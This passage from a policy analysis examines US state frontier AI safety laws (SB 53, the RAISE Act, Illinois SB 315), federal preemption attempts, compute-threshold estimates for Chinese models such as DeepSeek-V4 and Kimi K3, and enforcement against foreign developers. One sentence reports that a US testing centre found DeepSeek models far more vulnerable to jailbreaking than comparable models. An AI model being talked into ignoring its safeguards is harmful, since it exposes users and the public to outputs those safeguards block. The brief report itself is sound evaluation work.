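Other companies have withdrawn entire services. The AI therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois after the state reserved therapy for licensed professionals, according to AEI. Unlike SB 53, the Illinois law restricted the product itself, so a small adjustment would not have been enough.

*Our Response to Mississippi's Age Assurance Law* (2025) explains why the social network Bluesky blocked access from Mississippi. The law required it to check every user's age and obtain parental consent for minors, with penalties of up to $10,000 per user, and Bluesky said its small team could not spare the resources. It stayed in the United Kingdom, where the rules required age checks only for certain content and features. The block lasted from 22 August to 8 December 2025, when Bluesky reopened to adults in Mississippi, according to the Mississippi Free Press.

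Dreamwidth, an online journal service, announced a similar block, while the neighbourhood network Nextdoor only stopped people under 18 from creating accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bluesky's Mississippi Exit Highlights Cost of Age Verification*. The Mississippi Free Press reported that the larger social networks still had not introduced the required age checks by the time Bluesky returned. They had stayed in Mississippi without complying, an option that market-access theory tends to overlook.

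In January 2026, after its chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, the frontier developer xAI introduced one restriction for all users and another only for certain places. It stopped all users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, according to PBS. It blocked users from generating images of people in skimpy attire only where this was illegal, and did not name those places, according to Pakistan Today (2026). California announced an investigation the same day, and its Attorney General later demanded action within five days, according to *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. Malaysia and Indonesia had already blocked Grok, so California was not the only source of pressure for the restriction on all users.

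Frankenreiter examined the question on a larger scale, using privacy policies from 693 websites around the time the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. Coders read a sample of 150 US websites' policies by hand and found that 58 treated European users better than American ones. They also checked nine of the law's requirements. Fifty-two of the policies met most of them for Europeans, and only ten did for Americans.

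Some companies did extend the European rules to everyone, but the cost of running two systems does not seem to explain why. A large site can spread that cost over more users, so if cost were the reason, small sites should have been more likely to adopt one policy for all. Frankenreiter found that large sites were more likely to do so, and he suggests that large companies may have wanted to win customers' trust or head off American regulation. More recent measurements also show that websites treat users differently depending on where they are. On 525 popular websites, users in EU countries encountered about half as many connections to tracking services as users elsewhere, according to Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it*.

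This evidence weakens the case that companies will treat users alike wherever they live. The effect is clearest for safeguards that a developer can set for each user, such as filters, and weakest for a framework posted on a public website. Frankenreiter also notes that separating users by state may be harder than separating them by country.

None of these cases involved a frontier developer withdrawing a model from an American state because of a safety law. The closest precedent is the one Lofgren cited, Meta's 2024 decision to withhold its advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from Europe. Leaving California would cost a developer far more than leaving Mississippi cost Bluesky. It would also save little, because most of the work that SB 53 requires does not grow with the number of Californian users.

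Under SB 53's wording, withdrawing from California would not end a developer's duties. Launching a model later in California than elsewhere would not postpone the transparency report either, because the report is due when the developer first makes the model available to anyone outside the company. A later launch in New York would postpone the RAISE Act's duties for that model, provided the developer built it outside the state.

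Withdrawal from a state also does less to protect its residents from catastrophic risks than from intrusive products. If Ring doesn't scan faces in Illinois, people there have the privacy the state's law was meant to secure. But someone in another state or country could still use a dangerous model in a cyberattack on California, even if its developer withholds it from Californians.

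## The case for one federal rule, and the attempts to displace state laws

Supporters of a federal law want Congress to write one rule for the whole country because catastrophic risks cross state lines. Such a law could also end the state laws through preemption, the displacement of state law by valid federal law. Congress had not passed one by early December 2026, but federal pressure has already affected what some states do.

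### The argument for one national rule

A developer trains a model once and usually offers the same model across the whole country. California, New York and Illinois already require separate filings from it. Their deadlines for reporting incidents differ, two of the states require registration, and one requires an annual audit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington research institute, discusses similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. If twenty states passed their own versions, a developer would have to track twenty definitions of an incident. The largest states would also be setting rules for people who cannot vote there, which was part of Alan Rozenshtein's objection to SB 53.

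Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, made the commercial argument at a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026. He said the goal was "a harmonized national approach" rather than preemption itself (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His main example was online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it.

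The three frontier laws do not conflict in that way. A company can obey all of them by meeting the shortest deadline, filing in each state and paying for the Illinois audit. A single federal rule would save it some paperwork now, and more if other states pass laws that differ in substance.

Schruers also argued that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. Legal review of a new statute costs a small company about as much as a large one. But the state frontier laws already spare most small companies through their revenue and computing thresholds. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican, defends the federal FRONTIER Act on the same ground, saying it covers only a "handful of companies". Concern for small companies is a good reason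 for high thresholds, but a weak reason for Congress to be the one to set them.

The case for one federal rule is stronger when the developer is foreign. The federal government can restrict trade, impose sanctions and negotiate with China. On 12 June 2026, according to CSIS, it used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. California has no comparable tool. A state that sued a Chinese developer might also interfere with federal negotiations.

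President Donald Trump has argued that state rules are too risky while the United States is racing China for supremacy in AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report. This worry is more serious if states can enforce their laws mostly against American developers, who would then have to do paperwork that Chinese competitors could skip while selling to the same customers. The disadvantage is small under SB 53 because the leading American companies already published most of the required documents. A federal disclosure law would create the same disadvantage unless federal officials could make Chinese developers comply or keep them out of the market.

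Congress would also have more freedom than a state to set strict rules. A governor has to worry that AI companies will move to Texas, but a company can escape a federal law only by leaving the country, and even leaving may not be enough if it keeps its American customers.

### What the defenders of state laws reply

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, told the December panel that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. He said states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He wanted states to keep their authority over matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

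That is a large concession, because all three frontier laws are about catastrophic risk. Fiefia's own Utah bill would also require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. His position is consistent if he thinks states should act until Congress does, but it gives California little reason to keep SB 53 once a good federal law exists.

Alan Butler directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group. On the same panel, he accepted that a federal law could provide consistency, but wanted Congress to match the strongest protections the states have adopted. Courts could then settle direct conflicts through ordinary conflict preemption, under which a state rule gives way if a company cannot obey both laws or if the rule obstructs the federal one. SB 53 could therefore remain in force alongside a federal statute.

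Butler and Schruers disagree mainly about whether states should be able to set stricter rules than the federal one, as they could under a federal floor but not under a federal ceiling. Schruers's position requires something close to a ceiling, because each of the fifty states could add its own duties to a floor. But under a ceiling, a mistake by Congress would apply nationwide, and no state could correct it. Fiefia made this point about a proposed three-year ban on state rules, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

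CSIS argues that state experiments should inform a federal law. It notes that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main bill in Congress, follows the state laws closely. It uses the same computing threshold and the same figures for deaths and property damage, and its terms for hiring an auditor are much like those in Illinois.

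This would be the second step of the California effect, in which other governments copy California's rule, but here the federal version would displace the state's law. Congress let California keep stricter car standards under a waiver. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no such exception, so California would lose the power to set a stricter rule for developers that want customers there.

### What the president can do without Congress

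Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It required the attorney general to set up a team of litigators solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some money from a federal broadband programme and required the Commerce Department to list problematic laws.

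An executive order instructs federal officials but does not repeal a state statute or excuse a company from obeying one. Four days after the signing, Butler wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The AI Litigation Task Force can only ask a court to strike a law down, on constitutional grounds or because it conflicts with an existing federal statute. Until a court agrees, a developer that ignores SB 53 still risks a fine.

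The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports that the funding condition put up to $1.8 billion in broadband money at stake for California, which had committed much of it to specific projects days earlier. Broadband Breakfast describes the condition as covering only "non-deployment funds", meaning money for purposes other than building networks. If that is right, less than the full $1.8 billion was directly at risk.

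The administration was slow to follow through. The Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for naming the onerous laws, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). In June the Associated Press found no indication that the White House had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money. Broadband Breakfast later reported that the Justice Department had sued over Colorado's AI Act. That law required companies to test and disclose AI that makes consequential decisions about people, so the case did not concern frontier models.

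Two other executive measures have even less legal force. On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which only Congress could enact. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement, under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains an agency's interpretation of the law, which a judge can reject.

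### What Congress has tried

Congress can displace state laws directly. In spring 2025, House Republicans tried to use a budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, to ban state AI regulation for ten years. Congress dropped the ban, partly because members worried it would block laws against child sexual abuse material and a Tennessee law that protects country musicians, according to The Markup. The ban would have removed state duties on developers without creating any federal ones.

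Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 and considered using the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). That attempt failed in early December, and Trump signed his executive order about a week later.

In 2026 the proposals began to combine preemption with federal duties. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March discussion draft was meant to create a single federal rulebook. But its savings clause, which lists what the bill does not override, might have left many state laws in place, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

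Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more influential draft on 4 June. Their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on the use or deployment of models. According to a document from Trahan's office, cited in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of all three states, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. The ban would also have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

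The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock called it the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, told Roll Call that preempting state laws would be a "generational mistake". A leading House Democrat undercut the draft within a week, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

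On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced one part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The bill has three tiers:

- A frontier developer, which has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, would publish a report at each release and report incidents within 72 hours.
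- A large frontier developer would also publish a framework, register and pay for an annual audit. This tier covers companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.
- A very large frontier developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also hire a federally licensed organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

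These duties are stricter than those in the state laws. A Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and ARI had found that SB 53 lacked such requirements. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt.

Under the preemption clause in Section 9, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate companies that merely use AI, set rules for their own purchases of AI, and pass laws that do not single out AI developers.

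California could argue that SB 53's duties are not "new", because they predate the bill. But the sponsors intended the clause to cover SB 53. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names it, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is aimed at. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they fall outside the three areas. State attorneys general could sue developers under the federal act for up to $1 million per violation per day, but would have to pause their suits if the US attorney general sued over the same violation.

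Nat Purser, who had criticised the June draft, welcomed the bill's "narrower preemption" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The clause is narrower for California's law on training data, which is mostly about matters other than catastrophic risk. It is harsher for the three frontier laws because it has no expiry date. Keith reports Fiefia's complaint about the three-year limit as a criticism of the "Frontier AI Act", but that limit was in the June draft. Fiefia's objection is stronger against H.R. 9925, which would bar such state rules until Congress changed the law.

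The bill moved little after July. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists only the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which the federal bill would displace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which laws are more protective. SB 53 would be difficult to classify. It is weaker than H.R. 9925 on incident reporting, giving developers 15 days instead of 72 hours, but it protects whistleblowers, which the federal bill does not. A court that compared the two laws as a whole might reach a different result from one that compared them duty by duty.

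The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and bills that have not become law by then lapse. Their sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it would need a new number and have to go through committee again.

| Measure | Effect on the three frontier laws | Status in early December 2026 | When the new Congress sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium and defence-bill attempt, 2025 | Would have blocked them | Both failed | Nothing left to lapse |
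| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | None directly; directs lawsuits and funding conditions | In force | Continues |
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | None | Advice to Congress | Unaffected |
| FTC policy statement, July 2026 | None directly | Proposed | Unaffected |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Would bar them for three years | Discussion draft | No formal status to lose |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, July 2026 | Would bar most of their duties with no time limit | Not enacted; sponsors revising it | Lapses unless enacted first |

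### What SB 53 provides about federal law

California's legislature prepared for a federal law in two provisions of SB 53. The first states that the act does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. This adds little, because valid federal law prevails over state law anyway, but it does make clear that the rest of the act should stay in force if Congress displaces only some of its duties. An executive order does not trigger the provision merely by declaring a state law onerous.

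The second provision gives developers another way to meet the duty to report critical safety incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The federal standard must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to require reports to California.

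A developer that wants to use this option must tell the office. It then complies with California's incident-reporting rules by meeting the federal standard, and violates California law if it fails to do so. The option does not cover the published framework or the transparency report.

Because a guidance document can qualify, developers could avoid duplicate reports without Congress passing a statute. The voluntary scheme that Trump created by executive order in June 2026 probably would not qualify, since it concerns government access to models before release. H.R. 9925's reporting rules look strict enough to qualify, but as introduced the bill would displace California's own rules, so the option would serve no purpose. It would be more useful under a federal floor, where both sets of rules could apply at once.

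### How a threat can weaken state laws

A developer may delay compliance if it expects Congress to cancel a state duty. Suppose a company abroad is deciding in late 2026 whether to prepare for the Illinois audit, which starts in 2028. If it thinks a federal law will probably displace the audit first, waiting saves money. H.R. 9925 would strengthen this incentive because it would stop states from enforcing their existing laws as well as adopting new ones. A company that had ignored SB 53 might also hope to escape a lawsuit over its past conduct.

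Waiting makes less sense for the framework, because it costs little to write and H.R. 9925 would require large developers to publish one anyway. A company with staff in San Francisco also takes a bigger risk if it openly defies California in the meantime.

The documented effects so far are on state legislatures. Virginia lawmakers held back on AI legislation in 2026 because of the threat to broadband money, according to MultiState. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. The timing suggests that the lawsuits contributed to the change, but Colorado may have had other reasons.

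In Utah, Fiefia withdrew his bill earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it in the coming session. The White House called the bill "unfixable", according to the title of an earlier Broadband Breakfast article that Keith links to. Federal opposition is a plausible cause of the withdrawal, though Keith does not give Fiefia's reason. The Utah bill is the most relevant case here because its duties resemble SB 53's.

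Other states continued to pursue AI legislation. Illinois passed SB 315 almost unanimously in spring 2026, and its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the president's threat. A policy director at the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that legislators across the country had introduced more AI bills than the year before.

The states that held back still matter for the market-access theory. California's car standards became more influential as other states copied them. If federal pressure stops Utah or Virginia from copying SB 53, the law still applies in California, but a foreign developer loses fewer customers by avoiding every state with such a law.

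### Would a federal law reach foreign developers better?

H.R. 9925 does not exempt foreign companies. It defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a large enough model. In American law, foreign commerce usually means trade between the United States and other countries. The bill would therefore cover a company in Hangzhou that sells model access to Americans. It would also cover a company with customers in only one state, whereas New York's law applies only if the model has a link to New York.

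The bill's drafters also seem to have had foreign companies in mind. A large developer must list its principal place of business and, separately, every US office when it registers. The developer must also name a person to receive inquiries, but it need not appoint a US representative to accept lawsuits.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which is a much stronger power than any in the state laws. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to prison. An order would also bind anyone who knew of it and acted in concert with the developer, so an American business partner could not keep distributing the model without risking these penalties. The federal government could therefore cut off part of a foreign developer's American business even if the developer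 refused to cooperate.

An order would take effect only when officials serve it on the developer, which can be slow if the developer is in another country. The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, although they could still act on other grounds, such as espionage.

The bill's ordinary duties may not reach some foreign companies that SB 53 covers. To count as large, a developer must have spent $1 billion on AI development, and the bill counts only amounts "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce". Suppose a Chinese company has $600 million in annual revenue and spends $1.5 billion on engineers and data centres, all paid to other Chinese companies and residents. SB 53 would treat it as large because of its worldwide revenue. Under H.R. 9925, it could argue that none of its spending counts,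 so it needs no framework, registration or audit. Any purchases of American chips would weaken that argument.

The federal test is wider for some companies. An American developer with $200 million in revenue that spent $1.2 billion on computing in the United States would be large under H.R. 9925 but not under any of the three state laws. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies that the June draft's $500 million revenue test would capture. All five are American, but they are only examples.

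The preemption clause has no such limits. It protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, regardless of their size, spending or computing use. The Chinese company in the example would therefore escape SB 53's framework duty without clearly taking on a federal one. California probably could not have enforced that duty in China, but the clause would prevent it from trying.

A second gap could grow over time, because neither the state laws nor H.R. 9925 covers a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, even if better training methods make it as capable as a larger one. California is already reviewing its definitions and could lower the threshold. Under H.R. 9925, the responsible federal official could raise the threshold but not lower it, and states could not impose their own transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on the developers left out. Congress could close both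 gaps by preempting state law only for developers that owe the corresponding federal duty. The floor that Trahan proposed in November might also close them, depending on how the new text treats developers not subject to the federal duties.

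## Which foreign developers the thresholds cover

The figures for 2025 and 2026 suggest that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two of the best-known Chinese developers, were still below SB 53's computing threshold in the summer of 2026. If so, the law imposed no duties on them, however many Californians used their models.

### Compute first, then revenue

A developer's revenue matters only if one of its models exceeds the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Training after the initial run counts toward that threshold, including reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, counts "integer or floating-point operations" whatever their precision, so a developer can't lower its total by using low-precision arithmetic.

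Each model counts separately, so a company that trains ten models with 2 × 10^25 operations each is not a frontier developer. The developer must also have used the computing power itself. Fortune (2026) reports that the coding start-up Cursor used a model from Beijing-based Moonshot to help build its agent Composer 2. Even if Moonshot's model had exceeded the threshold, Cursor probably would not have become a frontier developer by building on it.

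A developer that passes is then subject to the $500 million revenue test, which counts its affiliates' revenue and sales anywhere in the world. If the total is below $500 million, the developer has only the lighter duties and no civil penalty for breaking them.

### A worked estimate for DeepSeek-V3

Outsiders usually estimate training compute with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

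A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

Many large Chinese models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks but send each token through only a few of them. Only the parameters in use count as active. *DeepSeek's* R1, the model that unsettled financial markets in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion at a time, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). It shares its design with DeepSeek-V3, released a month earlier, as The Decoder notes. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

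6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates the training compute at 3.4 × 10^24 for V3 and 4.0 × 10^24 for R1, which had further training.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection nevertheless listed R1 as an example of a modern frontier model in September 2025. It used the term loosely to mean the most advanced models of the time. Another of its examples, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is also below 10^26 by Epoch's estimate.

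A month later, Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote that the threshold would not cover DeepSeek's latest models. They did not take this to mean the models were safe. A US government testing centre had found them far more vulnerable to jailbreaking, in which users get a model to ignore its safeguards, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Newer models

DeepSeek's next major design took about three times as much computing to train as V3. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The rule gives about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, which is about a tenth of the threshold.

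This estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. DeepSeek then trained specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, and used them to teach one final model. SB 53 is unclear on whether the computing used for the specialists counts towards the final model. This makes little difference for V4-Pro, because the later training would have to use more than nine times as much computing as pre-training for the total to reach 10^26.

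Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is a closer case. Moonshot AI's specification summary, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters, about twice as many as V4-Pro. At that size, pre-training alone would reach the threshold at about 160 trillion tokens, almost five times what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro and ten times the 15.5 trillion that *Kimi K2* (2025) reports for an earlier Moonshot model. If Moonshot used 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did, K3's pre-training took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

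Moonshot also trained K3 extensively after pre-training. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes nine teacher models and 51.2 million sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers in which the company trained and tested its models. If pre-training took 2 × 10^25 operations, later training would still have to use about four times as many to bring K3 over the threshold. K3 is therefore probably below it, though this is less certain than for V4-Pro. If Moonshot trains K3 further to make a new version, all the operations used to train K3 count towards the new version's total.

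Epoch puts Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25, an estimate it labels speculative, and Zhipu's GLM-4.6 at 4.4 × 10^24. Both models date from September 2025. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has since released GLM-5.1, which The Decoder lists at 754 billion parameters. That is the total parameter count, but the rule uses the active count.

| Developer | Training compute | Revenue with affiliates | Likely status under SB 53 |
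|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (China) | V4-Pro, 2026: about 9.7 × 10^24 in pre-training | Not established | Probably not covered |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3, July 2026: about 2 × 10^25 if pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens | Recurring revenue above $200 million a year in May 2026 | Probably not covered; lower tier if K3 passes and revenue stays below $500 million |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3-Max, September 2025: about 1.5 × 10^25 (speculative); later models not established | Far above $500 million | Not covered on the 2025 estimate; large if any model passes |
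| ByteDance (China) | Not established | Far above $500 million | Unknown; large if any model passes |
| Tencent (China) | Not established | Far above $500 million | Unknown; large if any model passes |
| Zhipu (China) | GLM-4.6, September 2025: about 4.4 × 10^24; later models not established | Not established | Not covered on the 2025 estimate; now unknown |
| Mistral (France) | Not established | Not established | Unknown |

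Some American models are well above the threshold. Epoch estimates 3.5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 3 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, though it labels the Grok 4 figure speculative. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, also speculative, is only 6.6 × 10^25, so a leading model can fall below the threshold. The developer of such a model is still covered if it has trained another model above the threshold.

Brookings estimates that the law covers five to eight companies. One of those it names, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London but belongs to a Californian group, so its position reveals little about independent foreign developers.

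### Rich companies and start-ups

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance each take in tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly from businesses such as online shopping, games and advertising. That revenue does not make them large frontier developers until they begin a training run meant to exceed 10^26 operations. They would then qualify even if their AI products earned nothing in the United States.

A start-up can meet the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold, because money from investors is not revenue. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026, when its annual recurring revenue was a little over $200 million, according to Fortune. If it rented chips that can perform 10^15 operations a second, got 40% of that speed in practice, and paid $2 an hour for each chip, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Moonshot could afford that long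 before its revenue reached $500 million.

Moonshot might have more trouble getting the chips. United States export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the company had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it was short of computing power, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

Moonshot's $200 million in recurring revenue is also not directly comparable with the legal threshold. Recurring revenue is usually a recent month's subscription income projected over a year, whereas SB 53 uses gross revenue for the previous calendar year. If Moonshot passes the compute test, its gross revenue for 2026 will determine its tier in 2027. It would probably have been a large developer under the $100 million threshold in an earlier version of the bill.

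The rule on affiliates could change the result. Fortune lists Alibaba and Tencent among Moonshot's investors. If either company controlled Moonshot, that company's revenue would count towards Moonshot's total and put it well over the revenue threshold. SB 53 defines affiliates by control but doesn't specify how large a stake amounts to control. A minority stake would not normally be enough, though special voting rights might be. The same issue arises for DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer and has the same founder. If he controls both, the fund's revenue counts towards DeepSeek's total.

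### How an outsider could check

SB 53 does not require developers to publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders have to estimate it. They can work out an open-weight model's active parameter count from the published files, but not how many tokens the developer trained it on or how much reinforcement learning followed. For those figures they depend on the developer's own reports, which a company could stop publishing if it wanted to hide whether it meets the threshold.

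Another method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the share of that speed achieved in practice. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 of the chips in the example above would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 operations. Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5* reports that Moonshot's disclosures point to export-grade Nvidia chips and a second, unnamed supplier. Those details help in estimating the speed of each chip but not the number of chips.

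Epoch AI (2026) examined 1,604 Chinese job postings. Its best guess is that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. It acknowledges that the postings do not show how much computing power the companies have. Even a reliable figure for a company's total computing power would only set an upper limit on the size of a training run, because the company also needs chips to run experiments and serve customers.

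A developer's financial accounts can also put an upper bound on its training compute. Zhipu and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, have disclosed their spending on computing, which Epoch AI compares with the estimated cost of training the models they released about a quarter later. If a company's whole computing budget is too small to pay for 10^26 operations, it can't have trained a frontier model with that money. A larger budget doesn't prove that a company trained one, since it may have spent the money on several smaller models or on serving users.

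A high test score is a reason to ask how much computation went into training a model, but it does not show that the model is above the threshold. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that K3 ranks fourth of 580 models on an index of general ability, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. But Moonshot reported that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. If that is right, a run of 4 × 10^25 operations could produce a model that would have taken 10^26 with K2's methods.

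Chinese officials may know more than California regulators about how Chinese models were trained. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that China requires providers of many public-facing generative models to register them and pass a security assessment before release. SB 53 gives California no right to see those filings, whatever they contain about training.

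The figures needed to determine whether a company is covered differ by company. Moonshot's coverage depends on the number of training tokens for K3 and the operations used in its later training. Moonshot's audited revenue and its shareholders' rights would then determine its tier. For Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, the total computing used for their largest models would be enough. Zhipu and Mistral would need to supply both computing and revenue figures. A more precise estimate for DeepSeek's V4-Pro would be of little use, but the company's next model may be closer to the threshold.

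Developers that have only begun training are even harder to check, because the law also counts computing power they intend to use. An outsider would need the company's plans as well as its records.

### How the definitions could change

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, but it can only advise the legislature. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definitions by regulation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of that power among the concessions to opponents.

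Some developers will reach the current threshold even if the law doesn't change. An article on JD Supra cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. DeepSeek's pre-training compute roughly tripled in about a year and a half, from V3 to V4-Pro. At that pace, DeepSeek would reach the threshold in about 2029, though two models are weak evidence for a forecast. Moonshot more than tripled its active parameters in the year between K2 and K3, so it may reach the threshold sooner.

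Lowering the threshold to 10^25, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, would cover foreign models much sooner. Qwen3-Max would be above it on Epoch's estimate. V4-Pro would need about 3% more compute than its pre-training used, and its later training probably supplied that. K3 would exceed the threshold if it was trained on about 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than Moonshot used for K2. The change would also cover older American models such as GPT-4, which Epoch puts at 2.1 × 10^25, although the law's findings call for sparing smaller companies behind the frontier.

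The department could instead recommend a definition based on what models can do. Outsiders could easily check whether an open-weight model meets it by downloading and testing the model. But developers cannot be sure before training how well a model will perform, and the department must also aim for definitions that let them know early whether the law covers them. Under the compute test, a developer can plan its computing total in advance, but outsiders can't easily verify that total.

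The legislature could use the compute test to determine which developers need a framework during training, and a capability test to determine which models need a transparency report at release. A Chinese model as capable as K3 could then need a report even if its developer never disclosed how many tokens it was trained on.

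## What a state can do to a developer that ignores the law

Suppose California's attorney general decides to sue a company in Shenzhen that has published none of the documents SB 53 requires. The company has trained a model above the law's computing threshold and had revenue of just over $500 million last year. It has no office, staff or bank account in the United States, but it sells Californians access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model on the company's servers. No Chinese developer is known to fit this description yet, but some may soon.

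### Fines and orders

According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it.

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 17 hours of revenue. The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations, which the act doesn't explain. If the Shenzhen company released three models without transparency reports and never published a framework, it would be missing four documents, and the maximum penalty would be $4 million, or 0.8% of its annual revenue. The attorney general might also try to count missing quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. But that duty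 covers "any assessment" a developer has made, so a company that assessed nothing could argue that it had nothing to send.

A company that expected to pay $4 million would probably find it cheaper to write the documents. But SB 53 gives the state no power to stop sales if the company neither writes them nor pays. The act provides for injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it) only to protect whistleblowers.

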